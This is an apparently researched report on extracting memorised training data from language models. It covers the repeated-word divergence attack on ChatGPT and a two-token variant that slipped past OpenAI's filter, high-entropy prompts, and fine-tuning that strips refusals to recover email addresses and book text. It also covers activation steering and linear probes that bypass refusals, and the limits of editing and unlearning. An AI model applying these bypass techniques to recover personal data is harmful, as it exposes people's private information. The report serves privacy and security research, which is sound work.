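Security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox saw signs of the problem before the leak was known. In July 2023, they reported in *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023) that long runs of certain control characters, such as encoded backspaces, made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ignore their instructions or answer a question nobody had asked. The engineers thought the models had made up the strange answers. On 31 July, Nasr's team found long stretches of ChatGPT's output in the Pile and realised that some of the output was training data. Other people posted about the repeated-word trick in early August without making that connection.

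The team told OpenAI on 30 August and waited the customary 90 days before publishing on 28 November 2023. By then OpenAI had made a change, but it did not apply everywhere. ChatGPT refused the request when reporters tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. In a test described in The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, GPT-4 blocked the attack, and GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's developer service repeated the word endlessly without leaking anything. The copy of GPT-3.5 that Microsoft hosted on its Azure cloud still diverged into random text, but the reporter could not establish whether any of it was training data.

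Within days, ChatGPT began flagging requests to repeat words forever as violations of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. On 6 December, Chakravarti (2023) pointed out in *ChatGPT will take serious offense* that OpenAI's written rules, last updated in March, did not specifically ban asking for repetition.

In *Bye Bye Bye*, the Dropbox engineers Breitenbach and Wood (2024) found that the new filter blocked prompts in which a single token recurred many times. This closely matched the findings of Nasr and colleagues, who had reported that only single-token words caused divergence and that ChatGPT either repeated multi-token words correctly or declined the task. A developer who took those findings as complete would have had no reason to block anything else.

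On 8 January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood sent GPT-3.5 a repeated two-token string that one of them had found by chance in routine testing. The filter did not block it, and the model responded with text from the public documentation of a software tool. The next day, repeating a different two-token phrase made GPT-4 produce part of the Book of Genesis, although Nasr's team had been unable to get memorised text from GPT-4 this way.

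Neither result involved personal data or secret text. The evidence of memorisation is also weaker than in the original attack. Breitenbach and Wood counted more than 100 matching tokens in the software documentation, but these were spread over four sentences, and the longest match was 43 tokens, short of the 50-token standard. The Genesis passage was close to a modern translation but not identical, and it did not appear every time. Both texts probably occur many times in a large model's training data. The experiment showed that the filter had a gap and that both models still diverged, but not whether an attacker could have used the gap to recover personal data on the scale of the original attack.

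Breitenbach and Wood reported their results to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI confirmed them as vulnerabilities and asked for up to 90 days to deal with them. By 29 January, its service was also rejecting prompts with repeated multi-token strings.

The wider block and similar measures by other companies seem to have worked reasonably well against the original attack. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports tests of 17 chatbot products, with findings as of November 2024. The team tried five repeated-token prompts five times each on every product. The attack extracted training data in 2.4% of attempts, or about 10 of 425, all on one product, which reproduced a page from a mathematics teaching site. Almost all attempts to obtain personal data failed with every method the team tried.

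Unit 42 concluded that current models have "robust protections against data leakage attacks". Its tests don't support quite so strong a conclusion, because the team reused known prompts that developers had been patching against. Unlike Breitenbach and Wood, it did not change its prompts when a model refused. The results show that by late 2024 someone who copied the published attack would usually have failed.

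### Why repetition makes a model diverge

Nasr and colleagues had offered a partial explanation. Developers often join unrelated documents into one long training example, with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore text before a marker when predicting what comes after it. A long run of one word might have a similar effect, so that the model continues as if starting a new document, with no chat format and no request to refuse. The team found that an early Llama model's internal state during repetition came to resemble its state at the beginning of a text.

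Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out how this happens inside several open models. Their explanation centres on attention, the operation that gives each token, at every layer, a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. The weights add up to one, and many models put a large share on the first token, whatever it is. This token, called an attention sink, seems to absorb weight that isn't needed elsewhere, and models write less fluently without it.

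To use the first token in this way, the model has to identify it. In Llama 2, the first attention layer favours tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so the layer's output for it differs from the output for later tokens, which marks it as first. One or two neurons in a slightly later layer respond to this difference by adding very large values to the first token's internal state, and these values attract attention in the layers that follow.

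This method fails on a long repetition. In the first layer, the information a token contributes depends on which token it is, not on its position. Identical tokens therefore contribute identical information, and their weighted average is the same whatever the weights. A token that follows only copies of itself gets the same result as it would alone, so the layer marks it as the first token.

A real prompt usually has other words before the repetition, but their influence fades. If k words come before n copies of one token, their combined weight is at most a constant times k/n, which approaches zero as n grows, because no token's attention score can exceed a fixed limit. Yona and colleagues prove that as the repetition lengthens, the last copy becomes indistinguishable from a single token on its own. In tests on Llama 2, the two became very similar well before the prompt reached the model's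 maximum length.

The neurons then respond to the repeated tokens as they do to the first one, and the model forms many attention sinks in the wrong places. This disrupts normal processing, and the model departs from the task. To check that these neurons were responsible, the researchers switched them off in three Llama models and in Mistral, another open model. The unusually large values shrank for both the real first token and the repeated ones.

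The explanation has gaps. Some words in Llama 2 do not become sinks however often they are repeated, and the way its first layer identifies the first token was specific to that model. Yona and colleagues could not explain why a diverging model would produce training data instead of nonsense. Their main example of a leak, from a Pythia model, is a description of 3D printing that loosely resembles a page in the training data. A model could easily have written it without memorising anything.

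### Why a repetition filter misses related prompts, and a repair inside the model

A filter that looks for repetition can't catch every input that produces this fault, because the fault arises when the first layer processes a later token as if it were the first, and repetition is only one way to cause this. In Llama 2, different parts of the layer, called heads, handle different groups of tokens. Yona and colleagues created attention sinks with a sequence of different tokens from the same group. Such a prompt contains no repeated word or phrase for a filter to detect. They did not measure how often it leads to leaks, so their result demonstrates a way around the filter but not a working extraction attack.

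One proposed repair acts on the neurons instead of the prompt. It records the responsible neuron's activation on an ordinary token and holds the neuron at that level for every token after the first, so only the first token can become an attention sink. In the reported examples, a repaired Llama 1 model kept repeating a word on which it had previously diverged.

To check that the models still worked normally after the repair, Yona and colleagues ran five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning on Llama 1, Llama 2 and Mistral before and after the change. Llama 2's scores moved by less than one percentage point, mostly upwards. Mistral's fell on all five tests, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and Llama 1 lost 1.8 points on a test of truthfulness. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for most of them, but Mistral's consistent small losses suggest that the repair may reduce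 performance somewhat.

The repair is more general than a filter because it should work for any prompt that depends on the same neurons, including new ones. But the team did not measure whether it reduces leaks, and had no access to the OpenAI models on which the attack had worked best. The repair also leaves the memorised text in the weights, so another way of making the model diverge would get around it.

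### Uncertainty as another route

*Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, November 2025) looked for such a route by examining when a diverging model produces training data. It measured the model's uncertainty about its next token with entropy, the sum of −p log p over all possible tokens, where p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and, with base-2 logarithms, about 10 bits if a thousand tokens are equally likely.

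Ko and colleagues gave Llama 2's largest base model 500 repeated-word prompts, and it diverged on 78% of them. Whenever memorised text appeared, a sustained rise in entropy came first. Any rise was smaller or shorter when the model produced nonsense or just kept repeating. They infer that high uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of leak. The inference may rest on very few leaks, because in their main comparison the repeated-word attack produced an exact 50-token match in only 0.2% of outputs from this model.

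Their next experiment is better evidence that uncertainty contributes to leaks, because it tested whether prompts designed to increase uncertainty extract more text. The team used an automated search to find short token strings that kept the model's entropy high. With these prompts, 22.2% of the outputs from the Llama 2 base model contained an exact match, compared with 10.8% for random tokens and 8.6% for Wikipedia snippets. The searched prompts also did better than both alternatives on two other base models.

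Aligned models were much harder to attack. The table gives the percentage of 500 outputs that contained an exact match of at least 50 tokens.

| Attack | Llama 2-Chat (70B) | Llama 3-Instruct (70B) | Llama 3.1-Instruct (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wikipedia snippets | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Random tokens | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning attack of Nasr and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
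| High-entropy prompts with new fine-tuning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |

The repeated-word attack recovered nothing from any of the three, even though no outside filter was blocking it. When Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on ordinary documents, about 10% of its outputs contained memorised passages. The same kind of fine-tuning produced them in at most 1.4% of outputs here. These results are somewhat reassuring for developers, but results from one model family are a poor guide to another. In 2023, the repeated-word attack worked very well on ChatGPT but badly on open models.

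Ko and colleagues did better by combining their prompts with a new kind of fine-tuning. Their 18.8% rate for Llama 3-Instruct includes outputs in which up to 10 of the 50 tokens differ from the original. The rate for exact copies was 6.0%. They tested the prompts and the fine-tuning separately on only one chat model, Llama 2-Chat, where fine-tuning accounted for most of the gain. Without it, high-entropy prompts and random tokens both had a rate of 1.2%. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 3.0% for high-entropy prompts and 2.4% for random tokens. The link between uncertainty and leaks is therefore fairly well supported for base models, but much less so for chat models.

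The attack also needs more access than a ChatGPT user has, because the search for high-entropy prompts uses the model's weights and the researchers bypassed the usual chat format. Much of the text they recovered was factual summaries, software information and institutional writing, and they did not report a rate for personal data. Their results give reason to doubt that repetition is the only route to memorised text, but they do not show that the public could extract contact details from a production model this way.

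### Blocking an exploit and fixing its cause

Nasr's team had anticipated these events. In their blog post, they used computer security's distinction between a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, and an exploit, which is a way of taking advantage of it. If a website has a flaw that lets visitors slip commands into its database, a filter that rejects one dangerous command stops one exploit, but an attacker can often achieve the same result with another. ChatGPT's vulnerability was that it had memorised a lot of its training data and users could make it diverge, and the repeated-word prompt was the exploit.

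OpenAI's first filter blocked the exploit as published, but about six weeks after publication Breitenbach and Wood got past it with a small variation, which a second filter then blocked. Neither filter changed what the model had memorised. The repair by Yona and colleagues removes one cause of divergence, but the memorised text would still be available to an attack that works differently.

Filters are still useful because they protect people until developers can train a new model on cleaner data. Most attackers copy published methods and give up when these fail, so the Unit 42 results suggest a benefit. But it is a mistake for a developer to treat the failure of known prompts as evidence that the data is safe. More than 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week in 2023, and as far as Nasr's team could tell, nobody had noticed that it could release training data at such a rate.

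The team recommended testing the base model as well as the finished product, since chat training can hide memorised text from the usual tests. They acknowledged that a bad result for the base model need not mean the product is unsafe, because developers add safety training precisely to correct what base models do wrong. That argument is stronger for behaviour such as writing insults, which training aims to change, than for a memorised phone number. If the number is in the weights, its owner's privacy depends on every later layer of protection withstanding attacks that its designers have not seen.

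## Fine-tuning that brings memorised text back, 2023 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far used only prompts. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also change the trained behaviour that keeps memorised text out of a chat model's answers. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. According to OpenAI, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. The customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want, OpenAI runs the training, and the customer uses the altered model over the internet without receiving its weights.

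### Why more training can undo a refusal

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the customer's answers more likely. Safety training was a fairly small adjustment of the same kind, and the customer's examples don't reward the model for keeping it. If every example is a request followed by an answer, each step makes the model a little more likely to answer and a little less likely to refuse. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

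Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and also restore the base model's tendency to continue whatever text it receives. Chat training mostly suppresses this tendency, so a small set of examples can bring it back. Removing refusals alone doesn't necessarily make a model reproduce memorised data. When Li and colleagues got ChatGPT to answer questions about infrequent Enron addresses, every address it gave was wrong.

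A small set of fine-tuning examples can't teach a model the contents of thousands of web pages. If a fine-tuned model reproduces text that was not in those examples and is too long or arbitrary to guess, the text must already have been in the weights. Most of the studies below rely on this reasoning, and their weak points are mostly cases where the model could have guessed the text.

### Email addresses from GPT-3.5 Turbo

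Soon after the fine-tuning service opened, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023, *The Janus Interface*) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive, then asked it for the addresses of 1,000 other people in the archive. It got 699 right. Without fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts made the model produce an address 83% of the time, and putting real pairs in the prompt as examples raised that to 99%, but none of the addresses was correct.

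The 69.9% figure has the same problem as the earlier Enron results, because ten examples may be enough to teach a model Enron's address format. The jailbroken model mostly gave addresses at other domains, so it may have failed because it used the wrong domain rather than because it remembered less.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report separate results for GPT-2, which they had trained on the archive themselves. After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-2 model recovered 35.2% of all the Enron addresses tested, but only 3.7% of those outside Enron's domain. They give no such breakdown for GPT-3.5. When all the fine-tuning examples were Yahoo addresses, nearly 90% of the addresses GPT-2 produced were too, so the tuned model was at least partly copying the pattern of its examples.

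Guessing can't explain the results of another GPT-2 experiment, in which the targets were social security numbers, which nobody can work out from a username. Fine-tuning raised recovery from one of the 1,618 numbers (0.06%) to about 34 (2.08%). This shows that the method can recover arbitrary data, but the researchers had put the numbers into the model themselves shortly before, so the rate is weak evidence of how much a commercial model would reveal.

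Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of Llama 2 on 100 Enron pairs through Microsoft's Azure service. The model then gave an address 98% of the time, but never the right one. They suggest that Meta had left the Enron archive out of the training data, since Meta reported removing sites with a lot of personal information. But even without the archive, a model that had learned Enron's address format from 100 examples should have guessed some addresses correctly. Either guessing explains less of the GPT-3.5 result than it seems to, or the fine-tuning of Llama 2 failed for some other reason.

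To find out why a few examples help, the team trained a small GPT-2 model on name and address pairs, then on Wikipedia articles until it had largely lost the ability to give the addresses. Between these two points, the model's internal states for the pairs had changed little in most layers but a lot in the last one. Fine-tuning on a few of the pairs brought the last layer back close to its earlier state, even for pairs that were not among the examples. This suggests that the later training had disrupted the final step from stored information to output, and that fine-tuning on a few examples repaired it.

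Newspapers reported this research in December 2023. In November, Rui Zhu, a doctoral student at Indiana University Bloomington and one of the study's authors, had written to several people, including a New York Times journalist, at addresses supplied by GPT-3.5 Turbo. IAPP's *Researchers claim they found personal information using AI*, which summarises the Times account, reports that he obtained the addresses of more than 30 Times employees. The model gave correct work addresses for 80% of the employees tested, according to IBTimes UK's *New Study Links OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo To Alarming Privacy Threats*.

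According to Business Today's paraphrase in *Email used to log in for ChatGPT at potential risk* (2023), OpenAI responded by stressing its commitment to safety and its stance against requests for private data. The paraphrased response doesn't address customers who retrain the model to stop refusing. Chen and colleagues say that OpenAI acknowledged their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The Times case shows that the refusals were easy to remove, but it is weak evidence of memorisation. Staff at one newspaper usually have email addresses in the same format, so the model could have guessed them from the employees' names, and none of these news reports mentions a test on invented employees. The method also required the fine-tuning service, so an ordinary ChatGPT user couldn't have obtained the addresses this way.

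### Turning a chat model back into a text completer

Nasr and colleagues avoided most of the guessing problem by counting only exact copies of at least 50 tokens. In work from late 2023 and early 2024, they fine-tuned chat models to continue documents instead of answering questions. They used two sets of 1,000 examples, one of ordinary documents from the Pile and the other of memorised passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT with the repeated-word attack. They then prompted each model with 1,000 short snippets from Wikipedia and searched the output for text that appeared in their web corpus but not in the fine-tuning examples.

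The table gives the percentage of output tokens that belonged to such copied passages.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 4.27 | 16.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 11.35 |
| Llama 2-Chat (70B) | 0 | 0.12 | 1.44 |

Before fine-tuning, the figure for GPT-3.5 was higher than the 0.02% from the team's larger test, but both were tiny compared with the results after fine-tuning. Nearly a quarter of the outputs from the most affected model contained at least one memorised passage. The GPT-4 result matters most for judging OpenAI's patches because the repeated-word attack had failed on GPT-4, even though its weights evidently held a lot of memorised text. Fine-tuning cost about $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

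Llama 2-Chat reproduced much less memorised text. Even after fine-tuning on memorised passages, it produced about a third as much copied text as the Llama 2 base model, at 4.11%. Nasr and colleagues suggest that it memorised more text than their attack extracted. Ko and colleagues later found low rates in other Llama chat models too, so the GPT results may not apply to every model family.

Fine-tuning also gave the attacker more control than the repeated-word attack, which couldn't target particular passages. The team gave fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the openings of passages they knew ChatGPT had memorised, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75% of them. In a similar test, the unmodified chat model did so for 3.5%. For excerpts from published books, which may not have been in the training data, the success rate was about 4%. Fine-tuned GPT-4 also reproduced parts of several New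 York Times articles.

Very little of the recovered text was contact information. After the models were fine-tuned on memorised passages, automated searches found four phone numbers or email addresses across three GPT-3.5 outputs, and one in each of two GPT-4 outputs. The same kind of search found contact details in 9.5% of the outputs from the repeated-word attack. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since a snippet from Wikipedia is more likely to lead to encyclopedic text than to someone's contact page. Nasr and colleagues did not try to recover specific people's details this way, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the Janus study.

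### Whole books from newer models

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then prompted the models with summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. These prompts did not quote the opening of each passage, whereas the prompts in most extraction research do.

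The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of the books, though not in a single attempt. The team collected 100 attempts at every passage and counted a word as recovered if any attempt contained it in a run of at least five words that matched the book. They excluded runs that the summary had revealed. Much of the coverage came from short runs. When the fine-tuning data came from a different author than the test book, 77% of the recovered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 6% were in runs of 50 or more.

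Average coverage was also lower than the headline figure, at 49% for books by authors absent from the fine-tuning data and 35% for other books by the author whose work the model had trained on. Short runs of words can match by chance, and the team estimated this effect by comparing the models' output with unrelated books, which gave about 11% coverage. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored about 7% and never copied more than 26 words in a row.

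Chance can't explain the long runs of reproduced text, one of which exceeded 460 words. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*, a short children's novel by Neil Gaiman. The models could not have learned these passages from the fine-tuning examples, since most of the tests used models fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami, and these models reproduced books by more than 30 other authors.

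In a further experiment, the team investigated which feature of the fine-tuning released the text. They trained the models on the same task with other material and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels released about as much text as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long copied runs.

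Fine-tuning on the machine-written stories didn't work, though it should have if the attack only removed refusals or taught the model to turn a summary into prose. The fine-tuning text therefore matters as well as the task. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had to train on text they already knew from pre-training, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. This fits the Janus finding that real records work best as examples.

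But the control doesn't fully establish this explanation. Woolf's novels differ from simple machine-written stories in style and difficulty as well as in familiarity, and the comparison covers only one test book. A better test would fine-tune the models on novels that people wrote after the models' training ended. If that released as much text as fine-tuning on Woolf did, familiarity would not be the reason.

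The team also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at three stages, which gave the clearest evidence that chat training hides memorised text. The base model reached 92% coverage on one book and copied as many as 2,680 words in a row. The chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5% on the books tested, close to the level expected by chance. After fine-tuning on Murakami, coverage was between 49.7% and 80.3%. Meta publishes the weights of both the base and chat versions, so this comparison doesn't depend on guesses about two related but different models, as the comparison between ChatGPT and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did.

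One defence still partly worked after the fine-tuning. Google uses a filter outside the model to check Gemini's output for recited text. For some books, the tuned model returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book, which lowered some of Gemini's scores. The filter blocked some passages from the history book *Sapiens*, but Gemini's coverage of that book still reached 85%.

None of these experiments measured the extraction of personal data. Popular books were much easier to extract than obscure ones, probably because more copies and quotations of them appear online, and most people's phone numbers are copied far less widely. A provider can also check answers against a list of famous books, but a list of everyone's contact details would itself be a serious privacy risk. The book results do show that models released after ChatGPT's first patches still had large amounts of memorised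 text in their weights after chat training.

### Fine-tuning without real records

The Janus method requires an attacker to start with some genuine private records. In 2026 *Sleeping Secrets* tested whether a model could supply its own examples instead. In this attack, the model guesses answers for a set of names and is then fine-tuned on the guesses to which it gave the highest probability, without anyone checking whether they are right.

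The researchers tried this on six open models with about 0.1 billion to 4 billion weights. They first trained each model on name and address pairs from the Enron archive, then on unrelated Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to recover. One round of the attack raised the number of correct answers for 100 target people by 6 to 21. The largest gain was in a medium-sized GPT-2 model, from 42 to 63. Many addresses were therefore recoverable before the attack.

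The study controls for guessing much better than the Janus tests on GPT-3.5 did. The attack stores its changes in a small set of extra weights, so the researchers could add the same weights to a copy of the model that had never trained on the 100 target pairs. That copy got 13 right both before and after the change. So about 13 of the answers can be guessed, and the fine-tuning taught the model neither the addresses nor a better way of guessing them. The increase from 42 to 63 depended on the model having seen the targets earlier.

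The attacker doesn't need to know the targets' names in advance either. When the researchers built the fine-tuning examples from people outside both the memorised data and the test, the same GPT-2 model still improved from 42 to about 57. They found no target address among the model's guesses in that test.

The results have narrower implications for chatbots than the study's title suggests. Later training on unrelated text had hidden the addresses, and safety training played no part. These models gave wrong answers, whereas a chatbot that has had safety training may have memorised the right answer but decline to give it. Recovery was weak when the researchers paired names with answers at random, so that nothing about a name helped to predict its answer. This suggests that the attack would work poorly for phone numbers, which are almost impossible to predict from a name.

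The attack also had almost no effect after explicit unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen information. It raised recovery from 71.0% to 71.3% after moderate unlearning and left it at 32.0% after stronger unlearning. Unlearning had not removed everything, since at least 32% of the answers were still available without any attack, but this kind of fine-tuning brought back almost none of the rest. The researchers tested one unlearning method and one attack, and do not claim that unlearning is robust in general.

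### Screening of fine-tuning jobs

Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that the fine-tuning services for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had no effective protection against their attack. Providers have since added checks before and after training. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual check before training, in which software classifies the customer's examples and rejects the dataset if it flags too many. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service describes a check of this kind and a second check after training, which tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can use it.

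OpenAI also tests the model after fine-tuning. Its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists 13 categories of unsafe behaviour, two of which cover "sensitive" and "highly sensitive" data. If the model fails too many tests in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reproduces a log in which OpenAI's system ran such an evaluation before enabling a model. The checks may differ between models. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a file for its newer models but accepted the same file for GPT-3.5.

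There is little public evidence on how well these checks work, and most of it concerns harmful instructions. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested a more thorough check, an AI agent that examines the training data and compares the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. The agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Basic moderation of the data missed these attacks. At that rate, a provider that ran 100,000 honest jobs would wrongly flag about 1,000, so it couldn't easily make the agent much stricter.

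Legitimate fine-tuning jobs can also weaken a model's safety slightly, which makes them harder to tell apart from malicious ones. In one of the audits, a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions gave harmful answers to 7.3% of test questions, up from 5.3% before, and the agent correctly judged the job legitimate.

Extraction is especially hard to screen for because the training data can be harmless. A filter for hate or violence should find nothing to reject in a Virginia Woolf novel. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the companies' own services, so whatever checks were in place let those jobs through. None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers copying books, so this isn't a fair test of its privacy categories. A job like the one in the Janus study, with a file of names and email addresses, would be easier to spot. But neither the books study nor *Sleeping Secrets* tried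 to recover personal data from a commercial model that had to pass such checks. OpenAI also does not say in its guide how it tests for sensitive data or how many failures it allows.

OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning could no longer start new jobs from 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently used a tuned model lost that access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI also plans to remove fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on 23 October 2026. OpenAI doesn't describe these changes as a privacy measure in the notice, but ending customer fine-tuning blocks this way of recovering memorised text more completely than screening can. Models that customers have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

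No provider can screen the fine-tuning of an open model. Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that a closed model which customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open model than the label "closed" suggests. The experiments on memorised text support that view for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but filters outside the model, like Google's, still gave providers of closed models some control that publishers of open models don't have.

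## Whether refusal, deletion or private training removes the data

Memorised text can survive chat training, since fine-tuning attacks bring it back with a little more training. Someone with a model's weights can also look for the information directly in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. The last layer's list determines the next token. If researchers can read an answer the model refuses to give from its hidden states, refusal training has changed the model's output but left the information in place.

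### Reading refused answers from hidden states

The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known answers. If hᵢ is the hidden state for example i and yᵢ the known answer, they choose the weights w that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The last term keeps the weights small so that the probe doesn't just memorise its examples. The researchers then test the probe on new examples. Because a linear probe can do little computation, success on these suggests that the hidden state already contained the answer in an accessible form.

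In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Aryan Shrivastava and Ari Holtzman tested three small open chat models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one called Yi. They asked for figures that chat models often decline to give, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The models refused 63% of the time on average, and the researchers used jailbreaks to get answers. They then gave each model a neutral sentence that only named the country, occupation or person, and trained a probe to predict the jailbroken answer from the resulting hidden state.

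For occupations, the predictions for the larger Gemma model had a correlation of about 0.7 (1 is perfect) with the jailbroken answers on most questions, and above 0.9 on some. Many correlations for the two smaller models were around 0.6. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best.

Probes trained only on the base versions of the models, which do not refuse, sometimes predicted the chat models' jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. Chat training had therefore left some of this information in much the same form. This information also seemed to affect other output. When the researchers made the larger Gemma model choose which of two occupations scored higher, its choices for two of the attributes produced rankings whose correlation with the probe's predictions was above 0.7.

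However, the probes predicted the model's own answers, true or not. A model could estimate a country's average IQ from a general impression of its wealth, and a probe could pick up that impression even if the model had stored no figure. The probes did much worse on political leaders, the only real individuals in the study, whose net worth or number of children comes closest to personal data. A phone number would be harder still to predict, because nothing else about a person predicts its digits. Shrivastava and Holtzman show that refusal training can leave general associations intact, but not that anyone could use probes to read contact details.

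### Steering a model past its refusal

Researchers can also change a model's hidden states while it is answering, a technique called activation steering. Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, tested it with questions about the sexual orientation of 863 public figures for whom this information is public. When asked plainly and without steering, the most restrictive of seven open chat models answered for 1.5% of the people and the least restrictive for 84%.

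For three of the models, the team trained probes to predict from the question alone whether the model would refuse. Each probe used the output of one attention head, a part of a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens. Given one question that Llama 2 refused and one that it answered, the best probe identified the refused one about 89% of the time. The team then shifted the output of the most predictive heads in the direction associated with answering and repeated the questions about people for whom the model had not given an answer.

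Each person counted as a success if any of 66 steering settings worked. The percentages are shares of the people tested.

| Model | People tested | Model disclosed an orientation at least once | Disclosure judged true at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 769 | 628 (81.6%) | 505 (65.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 301 | 289 (96.0%) | 260 (86.4%) |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 264 | 212 (80.3%) | 146 (55.3%) |

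The disclosure rates are good evidence that steering can overcome a refusal, but the rates for true disclosures are much weaker evidence of memorisation. Sexual orientation has few possible values, so a model that gave different answers under different settings would often be right at least once by chance, and Nakka and colleagues report no comparison with guessing. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, judged which answers were true. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand only until they had confirmed ten true disclosures for each model, so the check doesn't give an error rate.

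Some of the confirmed answers also named the person's partner. A model is unlikely to guess a name correctly, so these answers are better evidence of memorisation. But they concern famous people, and the same facts about them appear many times on the web. The attack also requires the model's weights, so a ChatGPT user couldn't carry it out.

### Editing out a single fact

If refusal training leaves information in the weights, a developer might try to delete it. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) gives compliance with it as one reason to want models that can forget. Retraining from scratch without the data is the exact solution, but *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) describes this as infeasible for large models, so developers look for approximations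 that need less computation. Model editing changes a few weights to alter the answer to a particular question, while unlearning usually targets a whole collection of material.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, proposed a strict test for deletion. An attacker gets a fixed number of guesses, and the deletion fails if the true answer is among them. The test is reasonable for personal data, because a harasser can write to 20 possible email addresses. Someone who asked a company to delete their home address would not be satisfied if the model still reliably included it in a list of 20 guesses.

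Researchers tested deletion on general facts with one-token answers, not on personal data. They took 587 facts that the open model GPT-J had answered correctly. For each one, they made the model give a meaningless reply by using ROME, an editing method that changes the weights in one layer. They then tried to recover the original answer.

One attack used the model's weights and a technique called the logit lens. The researchers applied the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers to list the highest-ranked words at each stage. The deleted answer often ranked high in the middle layers and then disappeared before the end. With 20 guesses, attacks of this type recovered up to 38% of the facts, and with one guess, 18%. Another attack needed only the ability to send prompts. The researchers rephrased the question in several ways and sampled several answers to each version,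 which recovered 29% of the facts in 20 guesses. In the worst case, with a different editing method and dataset, an attack that used the weights recovered 89%.

If a question has only a few plausible answers, 20 guesses will sometimes include the right one even if the model was never trained on the fact. These rates include such lucky guesses, so comparing defences is more informative than looking at any single rate.

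Patil and colleagues designed one defence specifically against the logit-lens attack. It works as follows:

1. At each chosen layer, use the logit lens to find the probability p of the answer to be deleted.
2. Find the probability q of the word ranked k-th at that layer, where k is the number of top words an attacker might collect.
3. Compute the penalty max(0, p − q + m), where m is a small safety margin.
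4. Average the penalty over the layers and edit the weights to reduce it.

If the answer has a probability of 0.20, the k-th word has a probability of 0.01 and the margin is 0.005, the penalty is 0.195. If the k-th word's probability stays the same, the penalty falls to zero only when the answer's probability drops to 0.005, which puts it outside the attacker's list.

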